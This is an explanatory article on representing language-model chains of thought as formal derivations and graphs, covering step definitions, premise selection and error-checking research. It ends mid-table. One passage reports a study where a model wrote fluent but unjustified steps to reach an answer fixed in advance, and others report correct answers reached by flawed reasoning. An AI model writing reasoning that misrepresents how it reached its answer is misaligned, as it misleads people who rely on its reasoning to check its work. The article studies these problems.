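# Modelling chain-of-thought reasoning as sequences of primitive inference steps

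## Chains of thought and formal derivations

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a large language model writes before it answers. It is usually prose with some equations. Researchers who want to check or measure this reasoning often model it as a sequence of small inferences, each of which applies a rule to facts already stated and adds one new fact. The idea comes from logic, where such a sequence, written in a formal language, is called a derivation.

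### Language models and what they write

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More exactly, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To produce text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Later tokens can therefore depend on intermediate results the model has already written.

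The standard illustration comes from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more; how many does it have? Prompted for the answer alone, the model gave 27. Prompted to write out its reasoning, it produced something close to this:

> The cafeteria started with 23 apples. Lunch took 20 of them, which left 23 − 20 = 3. The cafeteria then bought 6 more, so it has 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9.

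Language models were writing out intermediate steps before this paper. In the history that Wei and colleagues give, Wang Ling and colleagues trained a model in 2017 to solve word problems through explanations in plain language. In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues built a larger collection of worked solutions, and Maxwell Nye and colleagues had models write down a Python program's intermediate values before predicting its output. The new method in 2022 required no additional training. Wei and colleagues put eight worked examples before the question, and a large enough model imitated their format. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the share solved by Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%.

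"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" also reports controls on LaMDA, a smaller Google model. Chains of thought raised its accuracy on the same grade-school math problems from 6.5% to 14.3%. Accuracy was 6.4% when the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and 6.1% when it wrote the reasoning after the answer. So the gain depended on writing steps with some content before the answer.

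Jurafsky and Martin describe how developers now train models to write chains of thought by default, without needing worked examples, using reinforcement learning on problems with a clear right answer. The model gets a reward when its response is verifiably correct, and training makes such responses more likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dates the large jump in performance from these "reasoning models" to late 2024 and 2025.

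### What a derivation is

LibreTexts' *Deductions*, a textbook chapter on mathematical logic, begins by fixing a formal language and three other things. There is a set Λ of logical axioms, a set Σ of further axioms (the givens of the problem at hand), and a collection of rules of inference. Each rule is a pair (Γ, φ), where Γ is a set of formulas and φ is the formula that one may write down once everything in Γ is available. A derivation from Σ is then a finite sequence of formulas φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ such that, for every φᵢ, at least one of these holds:

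- φᵢ is a logical axiom, a member of Λ;
- φᵢ is one of the givens, a member of Σ;
- there is a rule (Γ, φᵢ) whose premises Γ all occur earlier in the sequence.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Derivation, logical* gives the same definition but calls the givens hypotheses. It writes A₁, …, Aₙ ⊢ A when a derivation leads from those hypotheses to A.

The following four-line derivation uses two rules about numbers: transitivity (from s < t and t < u, conclude s < u) and addition (from s < t and u < v, conclude s + u < t + v).

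| Line | Statement | Justification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | a < b | given |
| 2 | b < c | given |
| 3 | a < c | from 1 and 2, by transitivity |
| 4 | a + a < b + c | from 1 and 3, by addition |

The third column lists the rule and earlier lines used in each step to help the reader, but the definition requires only that a suitable rule exists and that its premises appear somewhere above. A reader can work out the missing entries for a short derivation. This is much harder for a page of prose, and much of the work on chains of thought tries to recover that column.

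The definition is also stricter than ordinary mathematical writing. Suppose the only rule is modus ponens, which allows one to conclude β from α and "if α then β". Then from the given "every x stands in relation P to itself" one may not write "u stands in relation P to itself". Any reader would accept the inference, but no rule in the system allows it, and LibreTexts warns students against it for that reason. This strictness lets a computer check a derivation line by line without using the meanings of the symbols, but it also makes derivations, in the textbook's words, "difficult to write and hard to motivate".

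### Validity, soundness and right answers

An argument is valid if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion was false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. These are the definitions in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, and the difference matters for chains of thought because a step can follow perfectly from something that is wrong. (Logicians also call a whole system of rules sound when everything derivable in it is valid, which is a separate use of the word.)

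If a = 5, b = 2 and c = 9 in the four lines above, the first given, 5 < 2, is false, so the argument is unsound, though still valid. Its conclusion, 10 < 11, is true anyway. Invalid arguments can also have true conclusions, so finding a flaw in an argument never shows that its conclusion is false. For the same reason, a true conclusion is weak evidence that the argument was good.

Errors in a chain of thought can cancel. Suppose a ticket costs 8 dollars, Ana buys three and pays with 30 dollars, and we ask how much change she gets. A chain of thought might contain the steps 3 × 8 = 26 and 30 − 26 = 6, and end with the answer 6 dollars. The final answer is correct although both calculations are wrong, so a grader who compares only final answers would give it full marks. If the second calculation had been correct, the chain would have ended in 4, and the same grader would have failed it even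 though it contained one fewer error.

Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's chains that had ended in the correct answer to a GSM8K problem, and found that one or two had reached it by coincidence (their main text and appendix disagree on the number). In the example they print, 36 penguins are sunbathing, a third leave to swim and another third go in to eat. The model worked out that 12 left and then that 12 more left, and answered "12". That is the number still sunbathing, but the model never subtracted the 24 that left from the original 36.

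Later counts are far higher. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored the reasoning of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that, on GSM8K, 44% to 63% of their correct answers came with reasoning below the paper's threshold for acceptable quality. The result may not carry over to larger models. The two counts also measure different things. LaMDA solved only about one problem in seven, presumably the easiest, where there is less room to go wrong. Wei and colleagues also read leniently, passing five chains with minor imperfections, whereas the later study applied a numerical cut-off. The gap between 4% and about 50% on the same benchmark suggests the figure depends heavily on what counts as a flawed step.

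*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies the flaws it found in a small model's correct answers. Some are errors that don't affect the result, as when the model computes x = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks for |x|. Others are invalid methods that happen to work on the numbers given, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. In what the paper calls "miracle steps", the model produces confused algebra and then writes the correct value, x = 1003 in one case, with nothing to support it. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) has a similar case, in which the model assumes three values of an unknown function without explanation and takes the answer from them.

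A logician would treat these differently. The sign error is a bad step, but the question does not depend on it. Cancelling the 6s applies a rule that does not exist. The miracle step lacks both a rule and premises.

### Directed acyclic graphs

A graph shows which lines of a derivation depend on which others more clearly than a list does. A graph consists of nodes, which can be drawn as dots, and edges, which join pairs of nodes. In a directed graph, each edge is an arrow from one node to another. The graph of the derivation above has a node for each line and an arrow from each premise to the line inferred from it. Lines 1 and 2 each have an arrow to line 3, and lines 1 and 3 each have an arrow to line 4.

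The parents of a node are the nodes with an arrow directly to it, so the parents of line 4 are lines 1 and 3. Its ancestors are all the nodes with a path of arrows to it, so line 2 is an ancestor of line 4 but not a parent. A source is a node with no incoming arrows (here, the two givens), and a sink is a node with no outgoing arrows (here, the conclusion). The graph is acyclic if no path of arrows leads from a node back to itself. An acyclic derivation cannot contain circular reasoning, in which a statement is part of its own support. "Directed acyclic graph" is commonly shortened to DAG.

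Line 1 has two outgoing arrows because the derivation uses it twice. Because of this reuse, a graph fits better than a chain, despite the name "chain of thought". *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) makes the same point about reasoning problems in general, where models write their reasoning as a line but the conclusions often branch, merge and get reused later. One graph can also be written in several orders, since the only constraint is that every node comes after its parents. For example, lines 1 and 2 could swap places without changing the dependencies.

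Sinks are also informative. When LaMDA was asked how old Ann's brother would be in three years, its solution included the true statement that Ann herself would be 12, but no other step used it. The graph of that solution therefore has two sinks, the answer and the unused statement.

### Reading prose as a derivation

The proposal is to read a chain of thought as if it were a derivation. In the cafeteria problem, an easy case, the three numbers in the question are sources. "3 apples left" has two parents, the 23 apples and the 20 used for lunch. "9 apples", the sink, also has two parents, the 3 left over and the 6 new ones. *DAG-Math* (Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicit version of this proposal, in which the conclusion of each step is a node and the inference that leads to it is the edge or edges from its parents.

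One reason to read chains of thought this way is to find errors. If each step lists its premises, a checker can tell a step that is wrong in itself from one that correctly uses a wrong earlier value. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) puts errors of the second kind in their own category, because they turn one mistake into several. Another reason is to measure differences that answer scores miss. Zhang and colleagues compared families of models that solved similar shares of problems and found statistically significant differences in how coherent their written solutions were as derivations. A third use is in training, because a model rewarded only for correct answers would be rewarded for Ana's 6 dollars. Finally, mathematicians can prove theorems about nodes, edges and the probabilities of moving between them, whereas they can't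 prove much about "reasoning" in the loose sense. Zhang and colleagues hope this approach will lead to a mathematical definition of reasoning in language models.

It is less clear whether real prose can be read this way. People leave premises out of their arguments. "Juan is a bachelor, so he is not married" is convincing, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it does not have a valid form as it stands, and logicians disagree about whether to supply a hidden premise or unpack the word "bachelor". Grammar can also obscure logical form. "The King and Queen are visiting dignitaries" has two logical forms, and whether a given inference from it is valid depends on which one the writer meant.

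Models' prose has the same gaps. In Zhang and colleagues' account, the edge may be latent, meaning that the model states a new conclusion and leaves the reader to work out the justification. This is not trivial, even for a model. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested whether models could identify the equations that justified each step of a proof. Models sometimes recognised a step as valid but named the wrong equations for it.

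A step written in prose can also be literally false but still be good reasoning. In one GSM8K problem, a store hires 60 workers, a third of them quit, and then 10 more do. LaMDA wrote "60 - 1/3 = 40", subtracted 10 and answered 30. The equation is wrong, because 60 − 1/3 is 59⅔. Wei and colleagues counted the logic as correct, since readers can see that the model subtracted a third of 60. A program that checked the equation as written would reject it. The program could accept it only if someone rewrote it first, but then it would be checking the rewriter's derivation, which may be better than the model's.

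A deeper worry is that some chains were never derivations of their answers. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) gave a model a wrong answer and had it write the reasoning of a student who might have arrived at it. In one case the model solved the problem correctly, got 10, and then added an unjustified subtraction to reach the required 4. This shows that a model can write fluent steps towards an answer fixed in advance, but not how often it does so in ordinary use, since the instructions invited it. Wei and colleagues (2022) left open whether the network was actually "reasoning".

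Models could avoid the problems of prose by writing in a formal language such as Lean, where software checks every line. Zhang and colleagues object that for problems that ask for an answer, someone must first translate the question into the formal language, which takes considerable expert effort. They propose keeping the sentences in natural language and marking the dependencies between them explicitly. This still requires deciding where each step begins and ends, and the wording does not settle that, because the same passage can be divided in several ways. They report that most earlier work relied on stretches of text or task-specific annotations, without a formal definition of a step.

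## The atomic step: premises, operation and result

### Steps as pieces of text

The easiest way to divide a chain of thought into steps is to cut it wherever the model left a blank line. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), the vast majority of published work does this. *TRACES* (2026) lists several alternatives, such as cutting at every sentence, prompting the model to write a special marker between steps, and asking a model to insert the divisions. It finds no consensus on what a reasoning step is.

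Where blank lines fall depends on how a model lays out its text, so the same rule can divide different models' reasoning differently. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) applied one such rule to four models, with at most eight pieces per chain, and got exclusion rates from 0.0% to 14.0%. In one set of mathematics solutions, about half the chains reached the eight-piece limit, and their last piece held all the remaining reasoning. *Reasoning Jury* points out that when a model is asked to make the divisions, they change from one run to the next, and the model may alter the text.

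Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, analysed reasoning sentence by sentence, because a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to combine several steps. A language model sorted the sentences into eight categories, such as recalling a fact, calculating ("active computation") or checking earlier work. This suited their aim of finding the sentences that most influenced the rest of the reasoning, but the label "active computation" does not specify the calculation's inputs or the rule applied to them.

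### Steps tied to one task

Annotation for a particular task can be much more exact. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a known algorithm and the set of primitive functions it uses. Every node v in its graph has a value s(v). Unless v is an input, s(v) = f(u₁, …, uⱼ), where f is a primitive and u₁, …, uⱼ are the parents of v. For long multiplication, the primitives are one-digit multiplication, addition, taking the remainder on division by 10, carrying, and joining digits together. To work out 7 × 49, the algorithm first multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, keeps the remainder 3 as the last digit and carries the 6.

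This definition is formal, and Zhang and colleagues are a little unfair to group it with the heuristic ones. Its limit is that someone has to choose the algorithm first. A model that calculates 7 × 50 − 7 also gets 343, but subtraction is not on the list of primitives. For a logic puzzle about who lives in which house, the only primitive is filling in one or more cells of the solution grid, however many clues that takes.

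*The Imitation Game* (2025) also takes its steps from programs. Its "atomic state" contains the operands (copied from earlier in the text), an elementary result, and control statements about what to do next. Control statements have no counterpart in a derivation, which records what follows from what but not how the writer chose the next step.

Theorists usually specify what a step depends on and leave its content open. In *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods* (2024), each step depends on all the previous ones and on a hidden variable that represents the task. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, instead treat each state as a logical assertion and let the next state depend only on the current one. A step in a derivation falls between these two extremes, since it uses a few earlier results, some of which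 may be far back.

### Definition A.1

Zhang and colleagues wanted a definition of a step that would fit any mathematical problem. They call theirs "a first attempt" because the same step can be worded in many ways, which makes it hard to define precisely. Their definition therefore starts by removing differences of wording.

Let P be the set of strings of tokens. (They describe P as the power set of the vocabulary, which would consist of unordered sets of tokens, but they use it for strings.) Let V be the set of mathematical objects in canonical form, meaning that everything that counts as the same result has a single representation. The canonical map κ : P → V takes each string to its object. For example, it takes both "The value of our target is x + y" and "The target value is (y + x)" to Add(x, y), an object in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. The map has two properties:

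- It is idempotent: κ(κ(c)) = κ(c) for every string c, so applying it a second time changes nothing. Strictly, κ(c) is an object and κ takes strings, so one has to imagine writing the object out before the second application.
- It is presentation-invariant: it ignores synonyms, spacing, the order of terms in a sum and the choice of letter for a variable that only holds a place. It does no substantive algebra, such as expanding or factoring.

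If κ expanded brackets, (x + 2)² and x² + 4x + 4 would be the same object, and there would be no step from one to the other. A map that merged all equal expressions would also be impossible to compute, because no program can decide in general whether two expressions built from familiar functions are always equal.

Let F be the set of primitive operations, which may be calculations or inferences. Examples are a single algebraic operation, a single substitution and one application of a named lemma. Each f in F has an arity ar(f), the number of inputs it takes, and an operator ⟦f⟧ : V^ar(f) ⇀ V, which maps that many objects in V to one. The half-arrow means that the operator is partial: it may have no value for some inputs, as with division by zero.

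Definition A.1 then makes the i-th step a triple (Γᵢ, fᵢ, vᵢ), where:

1. vᵢ = κ(cᵢ) is the result, the canonical form of the string cᵢ that the model wrote;
2. Γᵢ ⊆ {v₁, …, vᵢ₋₁} is the finite set of premises, the earlier results that the step uses directly;
3. fᵢ is a primitive operation and vᵢ = ⟦fᵢ⟧(Γᵢ), so one application of the operation to the premises gives the result.

The definition assumes that the chain is already divided into strings, and κ gives only the result of each string. The premises and the operation must come from elsewhere. In the DAG-Math experiments, models list each step's premises by number and justify the step in prose. The experiments have no fixed list of operations, and they use sentences instead of canonical objects.

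### Thirteen steps about cycling

Zhang and colleagues print 13 steps, each with its premises and a line of code, for this problem: If Natascha cycles three times as fast as she runs, and she cycles for 4 hours and runs for 1 hour, what is the ratio of the distance she cycles to the distance she runs? The operation names below describe what the code does.

| Step | Premises | Operation | Result |
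| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | none | given | she cycles 3 times as fast as she runs |
| 2 | none | given | she cycles for 4 hours |
| 3 | none | given | she runs for 1 hour |
| 4 | none | name an unknown | her running speed is r km/h |
| 5 | 1, 4 | multiply | her cycling speed is 3r km/h |
| 6 | none | recall a formula | d = vt |
| 7 | 3, 4, 6 | apply the formula | running distance is r × 1 |
| 8 | 7 | simplify | running distance is r |
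| 9 | 2, 5, 6 | apply the formula | cycling distance is 3r × 4 |
| 10 | 9 | simplify | cycling distance is 12r |
| 11 | 8, 10 | form a ratio | the ratio is 12r : r |
| 12 | 11 | simplify | the ratio is 12 : 1 |
| 13 | 12 | state the answer | the final answer is 12 : 1 |

The code comes from a check of their benchmark. For 50 problems, people translated each step into code, noted which earlier variables each line used, and compared these with the listed premises. They used their own judgement for steps that could not be written as code, such as statements of strategy. The check confirmed the listed premises in 49 problems. In the remaining problem, a step about how many baskets Lauren makes depended on the statement that she plays basketball with her friends.

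Five of Natascha's steps have no premises. Three repeat the question, step 4 introduces a symbol, and step 6 recalls a formula that is not in the question. Definition A.1 requires a primitive operation even for these steps, but an operation with no inputs can return only one fixed result. F would therefore need a separate operation for every fact in every problem.

The smallest repair is to give such facts their own type of line, as logicians do with the givens of a derivation. Proof-writing software does the same. *Reconstructing veriT Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (Fleury and Schurr, 2019) describes the proof format of veriT, an SMT solver (a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once). The format has one command for assumptions and another for steps, because assumptions are "neither tautological nor derived from premises".

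### Order and repetition

The premises in Definition A.1 form an unordered set, but 30 − 24 and 24 − 30 are different calculations. Order also matters in step 11, whose premises are steps 8 and 10. The cycling distance from step 10 must come first in the ratio, because the reverse order would give 1 : 12. The DAG-Math instructions require models to list premises in ascending order, so the list can't show how a step uses them. The comparison with code would not detect this problem, because it checks only which earlier steps appear.

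Sets also ignore repetition. The area of a square with side s is s × s, which has two inputs but only one premise. A model may also reach the same result twice by different methods, and a set of results can't show which derivation a later step relies on. An ordered list of line numbers, with repeats allowed, solves all of these problems.

### Information that is not an earlier result

Suppose a model has x + 3 = 10 and subtracts 3 from both sides. The equation is an earlier result, but the decision to subtract 3 is not. Subtracting 5 would be equally valid, though less useful. "Subtract 3" could be its own operation, much as Dziri and colleagues have a primitive specifically for remainders on division by 10, but F would then have to include a separate operation for every number.

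A simpler approach is to give operations a second list of inputs, called arguments. In *Proof rules*, the documentation of another SMT solver, cvc5, each rule has premises, arguments, a conclusion and sometimes a side condition. For instance, the rule AND_ELIM takes a premise of the form "F₁ and F₂ and … and Fₙ" and a number i as its argument, and concludes Fᵢ.

General statements are harder to model because the same statement can give different results. The formula d = vt holds for any journey at a steady speed, and the cycling solution uses it once for each of its two journeys. An operator that took only the general statement would have to return both results, but a function can return only one. One solution is to replace the function with a relation, so that a step is correct if its premises and result stand in the relation for that rule. The rules in the logic textbook already have this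 form, since each pairs a set of premises with a permitted conclusion. The alternative is to record the writer's choice, here the journey, as an argument of the function, which makes the result unique again.

The argument is usually the better choice, because a checker that has only the relation must work out which instance the writer meant. In Fleury and Schurr's example, veriT lists the terms it substitutes for the variables, even though they can be recovered from the formula. The list helps because veriT also rewrites formulas without recording a step, for example by removing double negations or swapping the two sides of an equation, and this obscures which terms it used. A canonical map also makes unrecorded changes, so it could cause the same problem.

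Some rules have no natural argument. For example, x > 5 implies x > 4, x > 3 and any other weaker bound. The argument can then be the desired result itself, which the operator returns if it follows. cvc5 does this when it reorders the parts of an "or" statement. The argument is the reordered statement, and the side condition is that both versions have the same parts. Any relation can become a function in this way, so the two repairs allow the same steps. But the side condition alone then determines which results the rule allows. cvc5's TRUST rule, used for inferences that cvc5 can't formally justify, also takes its conclusion as an argument.

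### Conditions that depend on other facts

Partial operators handle 5 ÷ 0 well because the zero divisor is visible in the input. Step 12 is harder for them because it cancels r from 12r : r, which is valid only if r is not zero, and the expression doesn't show whether it is. A reader knows r is not zero because Natascha was moving, but no step states that she was.

SymPy cancelled the r anyway when it ran the code. But according to *SymPy* (2016), the library leaves √(t²) unsimplified by default, and simplifies it to t once the user has declared t positive.

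Making the condition a premise fixes this. For example, cvc5 has a rule that changing one position in an array leaves the value at a second position unchanged, and the rule requires a premise that the two positions differ. A partial operator can still handle conditions that a checker can verify directly from the inputs.

### Expressions and assertions

The examples in the DAG-Math paper include both expressions, such as "(x + y)²", and assertions, such as "Log(x − 1) requires x > 1". Expressions are neither true nor false, so only assertions can be premises in a valid argument. The standard example of κ turns an assertion into an expression by changing "The value of our target is x + y" to Add(x, y), which no longer records what has that value. Step 3 in the cycling code is also an expression, the number 1.

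The benchmark's instructions are stricter than the definition because they require exactly one assertion in each node. An expression becomes an assertion if we write it as an equation, such as "cycling distance = 12r". Likewise, when cvc5 evaluates a term, the conclusion is an equation between the term and its value.

### What the canonical form hides

Which steps exist also depends on the canonical form. SymPy's user guide calls its choice of form arbitrary and says it aims for speed and for what a person would write by hand. The library automatically turns b·a − 4 + b + a·b + 4 + (a + b)² into 2ab + b + (a + b)². It leaves the square unexpanded, as κ should, and Brown University's *SymPy's Architecture* confirms that the library treats (x + 2)² and x² + 4x + 4 as different. But it also collects terms and does arithmetic, so those operations would not count as steps if κ used this form.

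For the cycling problem, this means that SymPy turns 3r × 4 into 12r as soon as it builds the expression. Steps 9 and 10 are then the same object, so step 10 has its own result as its premise. (The last step in the paper's expansion of (x + y)² disappears in the same way.) *Unevaluated Expressions*, a page by Aaron on the SymPy wiki, describes an option that prevents this by keeping 3 × 4 as a product. Listing exactly which differences κ ignores, and leaving all arithmetic to the operations, would fix the definition.

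*ARBOR* (2026) uses a language model to translate prose solutions to logic puzzles into a fixed list of entities and predicates, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" become the same statement. Its accuracy is at least 0.89 on every task. That is good for a single step, but if errors were independent, an accuracy of 0.89 would leave only about one in five 13-step solutions without a mistake. Ordinary mathematical prose is probably harder to translate because its vocabulary isn't fixed in advance.

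### The repaired step

It is also better to change the definition so that a step records what the writer claims, and to treat correctness as a separate property. Definition A.1 requires the operation to give the stated result, so a wrong calculation is not a step. Zhang and colleagues intended this. They assume that each step is correct and leave calculation errors to other tools. But a checker has to be able to represent 30 − 26 = 6 to reject it.

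With these repairs, a solution is a numbered list of lines. Each line has one assertion in canonical form as its result, and v(k) is the result on line k. A line may be a source, which states where its assertion comes from, such as the question, a choice of notation or background knowledge. Otherwise it is an atomic step, which consists of:

- premises (p₁, …, pₙ), an ordered list of earlier line numbers, with repeats allowed;
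- a primitive operation f from the set F;
- arguments (a₁, …, aₘ), which are terms, numbers or formulas that the operation needs in addition to its premises;
- a result, the assertion on the new line.

The operator now has the form ⟦f⟧ : Vⁿ × Tᵐ ⇀ V, where T is the set of possible arguments and n or m may be zero. The step on line i is correct if ⟦f⟧(v(p₁), …, v(pₙ); a₁, …, aₘ) is defined and equals v(i).

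This is close to what SMT solvers already output. A step in veriT's format has an index, a formula, a rule, premises, arguments and a context for handling variables. *PICID* (2025) describes Alethe, a standard format for such proofs, in which each step applies a rule to premises. Arguments have been slower to appear in formats for language models. The format in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) has an identifier, dependencies, a conclusion and a rule, but no field for arguments.

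Here are some of the difficult steps in the repaired form, with the premises written out in place of their line numbers.

| Premises, in order | Operation | Arguments | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cycling distance = 12r; running distance = r | form a ratio | none | ratio = 12r : r |
| ratio = 12r : r; r ≠ 0 | cancel a common factor | r | ratio = 12 : 1 |
| x + 3 = 10 | subtract from both sides | 3 | x + 3 − 3 = 10 − 3 |
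| for every steady journey, distance = speed × time | instantiate | the cycling journey | cycling distance = cycling speed × cycling time |

The last row covers only part of step 9 in the original solution, which also substitutes 3r for the speed and 4 for the time. Step 9 therefore counts as one step only if F contains an operation that combines the one in the last row with these substitutions, but Zhang and colleagues give examples of primitive operations, not a complete list.

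## Premises and temporary assumptions

Each atomic step lists the earlier lines it uses. An obvious rule for choosing these lines is to take the smallest set of earlier results from which the new result follows. This excludes irrelevant lines, but several sets can qualify.

### Minimal premise sets

Suppose a box holds only red and blue pens, and a solution contains these lines:

1. The box holds 30 pens. (given)
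2. Twelve pens are red. (given)
3. Eighteen pens are blue. (from 1 and 2)
4. There are 6 more blue pens than red pens.

Line 4 follows from lines 2 and 3, because 18 − 12 = 6. It also follows from lines 1 and 2, and from lines 1 and 3, with a little more arithmetic. No single line is enough, so each of the three pairs is a smallest sufficient set.

The choice of premises matters when a line is wrong. Suppose line 3 gave 17 blue pens and line 4 gave a difference of 5. Line 4 would follow from lines 2 and 3, so its error would be a consequence of the mistake in line 3, not a second mistake. But line 4 would not follow from lines 1 and 2, so a checker that used those lines as premises would count two mistakes.

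Definition A.1 narrows the choice by allowing only one application of one primitive operation. Only lines 2 and 3 give line 4 in a single subtraction. Some ties remain. If a solution has established both a = 0 and b = 0, then ab = 0 follows from either one by the same rule.

The idea of a smallest set of premises is only useful if the size of a step is limited. Otherwise, no step would need any premise except the question, because the givens of a well-posed problem already imply its answer. Similarly, the last line of a proof would not need the earlier lines, because a theorem follows from the axioms alone.

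*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (PARC for short) gives two conditions for a set P of earlier steps to be the premises of a step s:

- Verifiability: P alone is enough to verify s, written F(s | P) = 1.
- Minimality: P is no longer enough if any member p is removed, written F(s | P \ {p}) = 0.

A set can be minimal in this sense without being the smallest. If another line read "the box holds 12 red and 18 blue pens", that line alone would support line 4, but lines 2 and 3 would still be a minimal pair. The function F "estimates" whether a step is verifiable, and the paper does not say how much work a verifier may do in a single check. In practice, a language model makes that judgement.

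Zhang and colleagues also ask models for minimal premises, but they tell the model to revise its premise lists until each line except the last is used by a later step. These instructions conflict when a line is irrelevant, because the model must then list it as a premise for a step that doesn't need it.

### Checking each step against its premises

PARC compares two ways of finding premises. In the first, a model sees the question, the solution so far and the next step, and lists all the premises at once. In the second, it judges separately whether each earlier step is a premise. The second method needs many more queries and gave worse results overall. For GPT-4o on correct GSM8K solutions, recall (the share of true premises it found) rose from 94% to 99%, but precision (the share of its listed premises that were true ones) fell from 89% to 75%. Models using the second method often included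 premises of premises.

With the first method, Llama 3.1 70B had a recall of 96% to 98% and a precision of 70% to 81% on four datasets. The much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B found only 60% to 73% of the premises. The paper treats recall as more important because a missing premise can make a good step impossible to verify, while an extra one cannot. But if an extra premise is wrong, the method will report that a sound step depends on an error.

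PARC calls a step that is sound in itself but has a faulty premise an *accumulation error*, and a step that is wrong in itself a *native error*. To tell them apart, the method makes three checks:

1. A model looks at the step alone and checks its calculations.
2. A model looks at the question, the step and its premises, assumes that the premises are true, and decides whether the step follows.
3. A program goes through the graph and marks each otherwise correct step that has a faulty premise.

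To test this, *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* introduces a dataset called PERL. Llama 3.1 8B wrote solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), Orca-Math and MetaMathQA. The dataset includes 203 solutions with correct answers, 214 with wrong answers, and 190 correct solutions into which GPT-4o inserted an error, changing the later steps to match. OpenAI's o1-preview labelled the premises and errors. Two of the paper's authors inspected 71 samples and disagreed with the premises in 4 and the error labels in 5. The labels include 764 native errors and 741 accumulation errors, so almost half of the faulty steps only passed on an earlier mistake.

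The table shows how often two models labelled steps correctly in GSM8K solutions with wrong answers. In the "premises only" rows, the models had to find the premises themselves.

| Model and context | Correct steps | Native errors | Accumulation errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B, whole solution | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, whole solution | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
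| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

The paper attributes the improvement to removing irrelevant context, which it says makes models less likely to approve everything. But the two methods also divide the task differently. The whole-solution method uses one prompt to get one of several labels, whereas PARC uses two prompts and a program to handle accumulation errors, where the gains are largest. A fairer test would have split the task the same way but shown the model the whole solution.

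Less context can also hurt. Llama 3.1 8B's overall accuracy on MATH fell from 60% to 55% because it wrongly rejected many more good steps. On solutions with correct answers, its accuracy fell from 91% to 51%. Larger models lost much less, and giving them o1-preview's premises in place of their own usually made little difference, so finding the premises was not their main obstacle. Inserted errors were easier to spot than natural ones. GPT-4o, reading whole GSM8K solutions, scored 75% on inserted errors and 54% on natural ones, so tests that rely on inserted errors may overstate how well a checker works.

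### Unstated premises

A solution may depend on premises that the question leaves out. If a question asks how much Tom saves in two weeks at 5 dollars a day, a solution might begin "two weeks is 14 days", which depends on the unstated fact that a week has 7 days. Other unstated premises are conventions. The equation log 100 = 2 is true if "log" means the logarithm to base 10, but false if it means the natural logarithm. In geometry, people often read facts off a diagram, such as that D lies between A and B, and then write AD + DB = AB. Even when the question states the order of the points, a model may not cite it, as in a heptagon problem that Zhang and colleagues analyse.

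One option is to list every recalled fact. Zhang and colleagues' instructions give each fact or formula its own line, like d = vt in the cycling problem. A checker can then test "two weeks is 14 days" against premises that are all written down, and it can reject a false fact such as "a week has 5 days". But recalled facts have an empty premise list, like facts copied from the question, so a checker that automatically accepts every line without premises would accept a misremembered formula.

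Their examples also don't follow the rule consistently. One step counts the numbers divisible by 2, 3 or 5 with the inclusion–exclusion formula, which corrects for numbers counted more than once. The step cites the lines that contain the counts, but the formula appears only in the step's justification. One could call the formula a rule rather than a premise, but one could say the same of d = vt.

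A second option is to list everything already known as a single premise. PARC's labelling instructions do this with a "Step 0" that contains the question and basic mathematical principles. This keeps premise lists short, but Step 0 has no fixed contents. If a step cites it, the checker has to guess which principle the writer meant and decide whether it is true. A step could cite Step 0 to justify a false rule, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64. Requiring a minimal set of premises doesn't prevent this, because Step 0 counts as one premise however many facts the step takes from it.

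The last option is to ignore unstated premises. A strict entailment check will then reject "two weeks is 14 days", along with a large share of ordinary reasoning. A language model used as a checker will probably accept it, but only by filling in the missing fact without recording it. Two such checkers could disagree about log 100 = 2 because they assumed different bases, and their output would not show why. It is safer for the checker to infer the missing premises and write them down, as the VeriCoT system does, so that someone can review them.

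### Assumptions that hold for part of a proof

Mathematicians often assume something temporarily to see what follows. In a proof by contradiction, they assume the claim is false and derive a contradiction. In a proof by cases, they assume each possibility in turn and show that each leads to the same result. The intermediate steps hold only under the assumption, but a list of premises, operations and results does not record this.

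In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues argue that their graphs cover such proofs:

1. Each line of a derivation uses only earlier lines, so if each occurrence of a formula is a node, the graph has no cycles.
2. Proof by contradiction is one of the rules. If assuming "not P" leads to a contradiction, one may conclude P. In the graph, P depends on the part of the proof that runs from the assumption to the contradiction, which they call "a conditional branch that is closed".

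This does show that the graph is acyclic. But suppose a problem states that x² = 9 and asks for x + 1, and a model writes:

| Line | Result | Premises |
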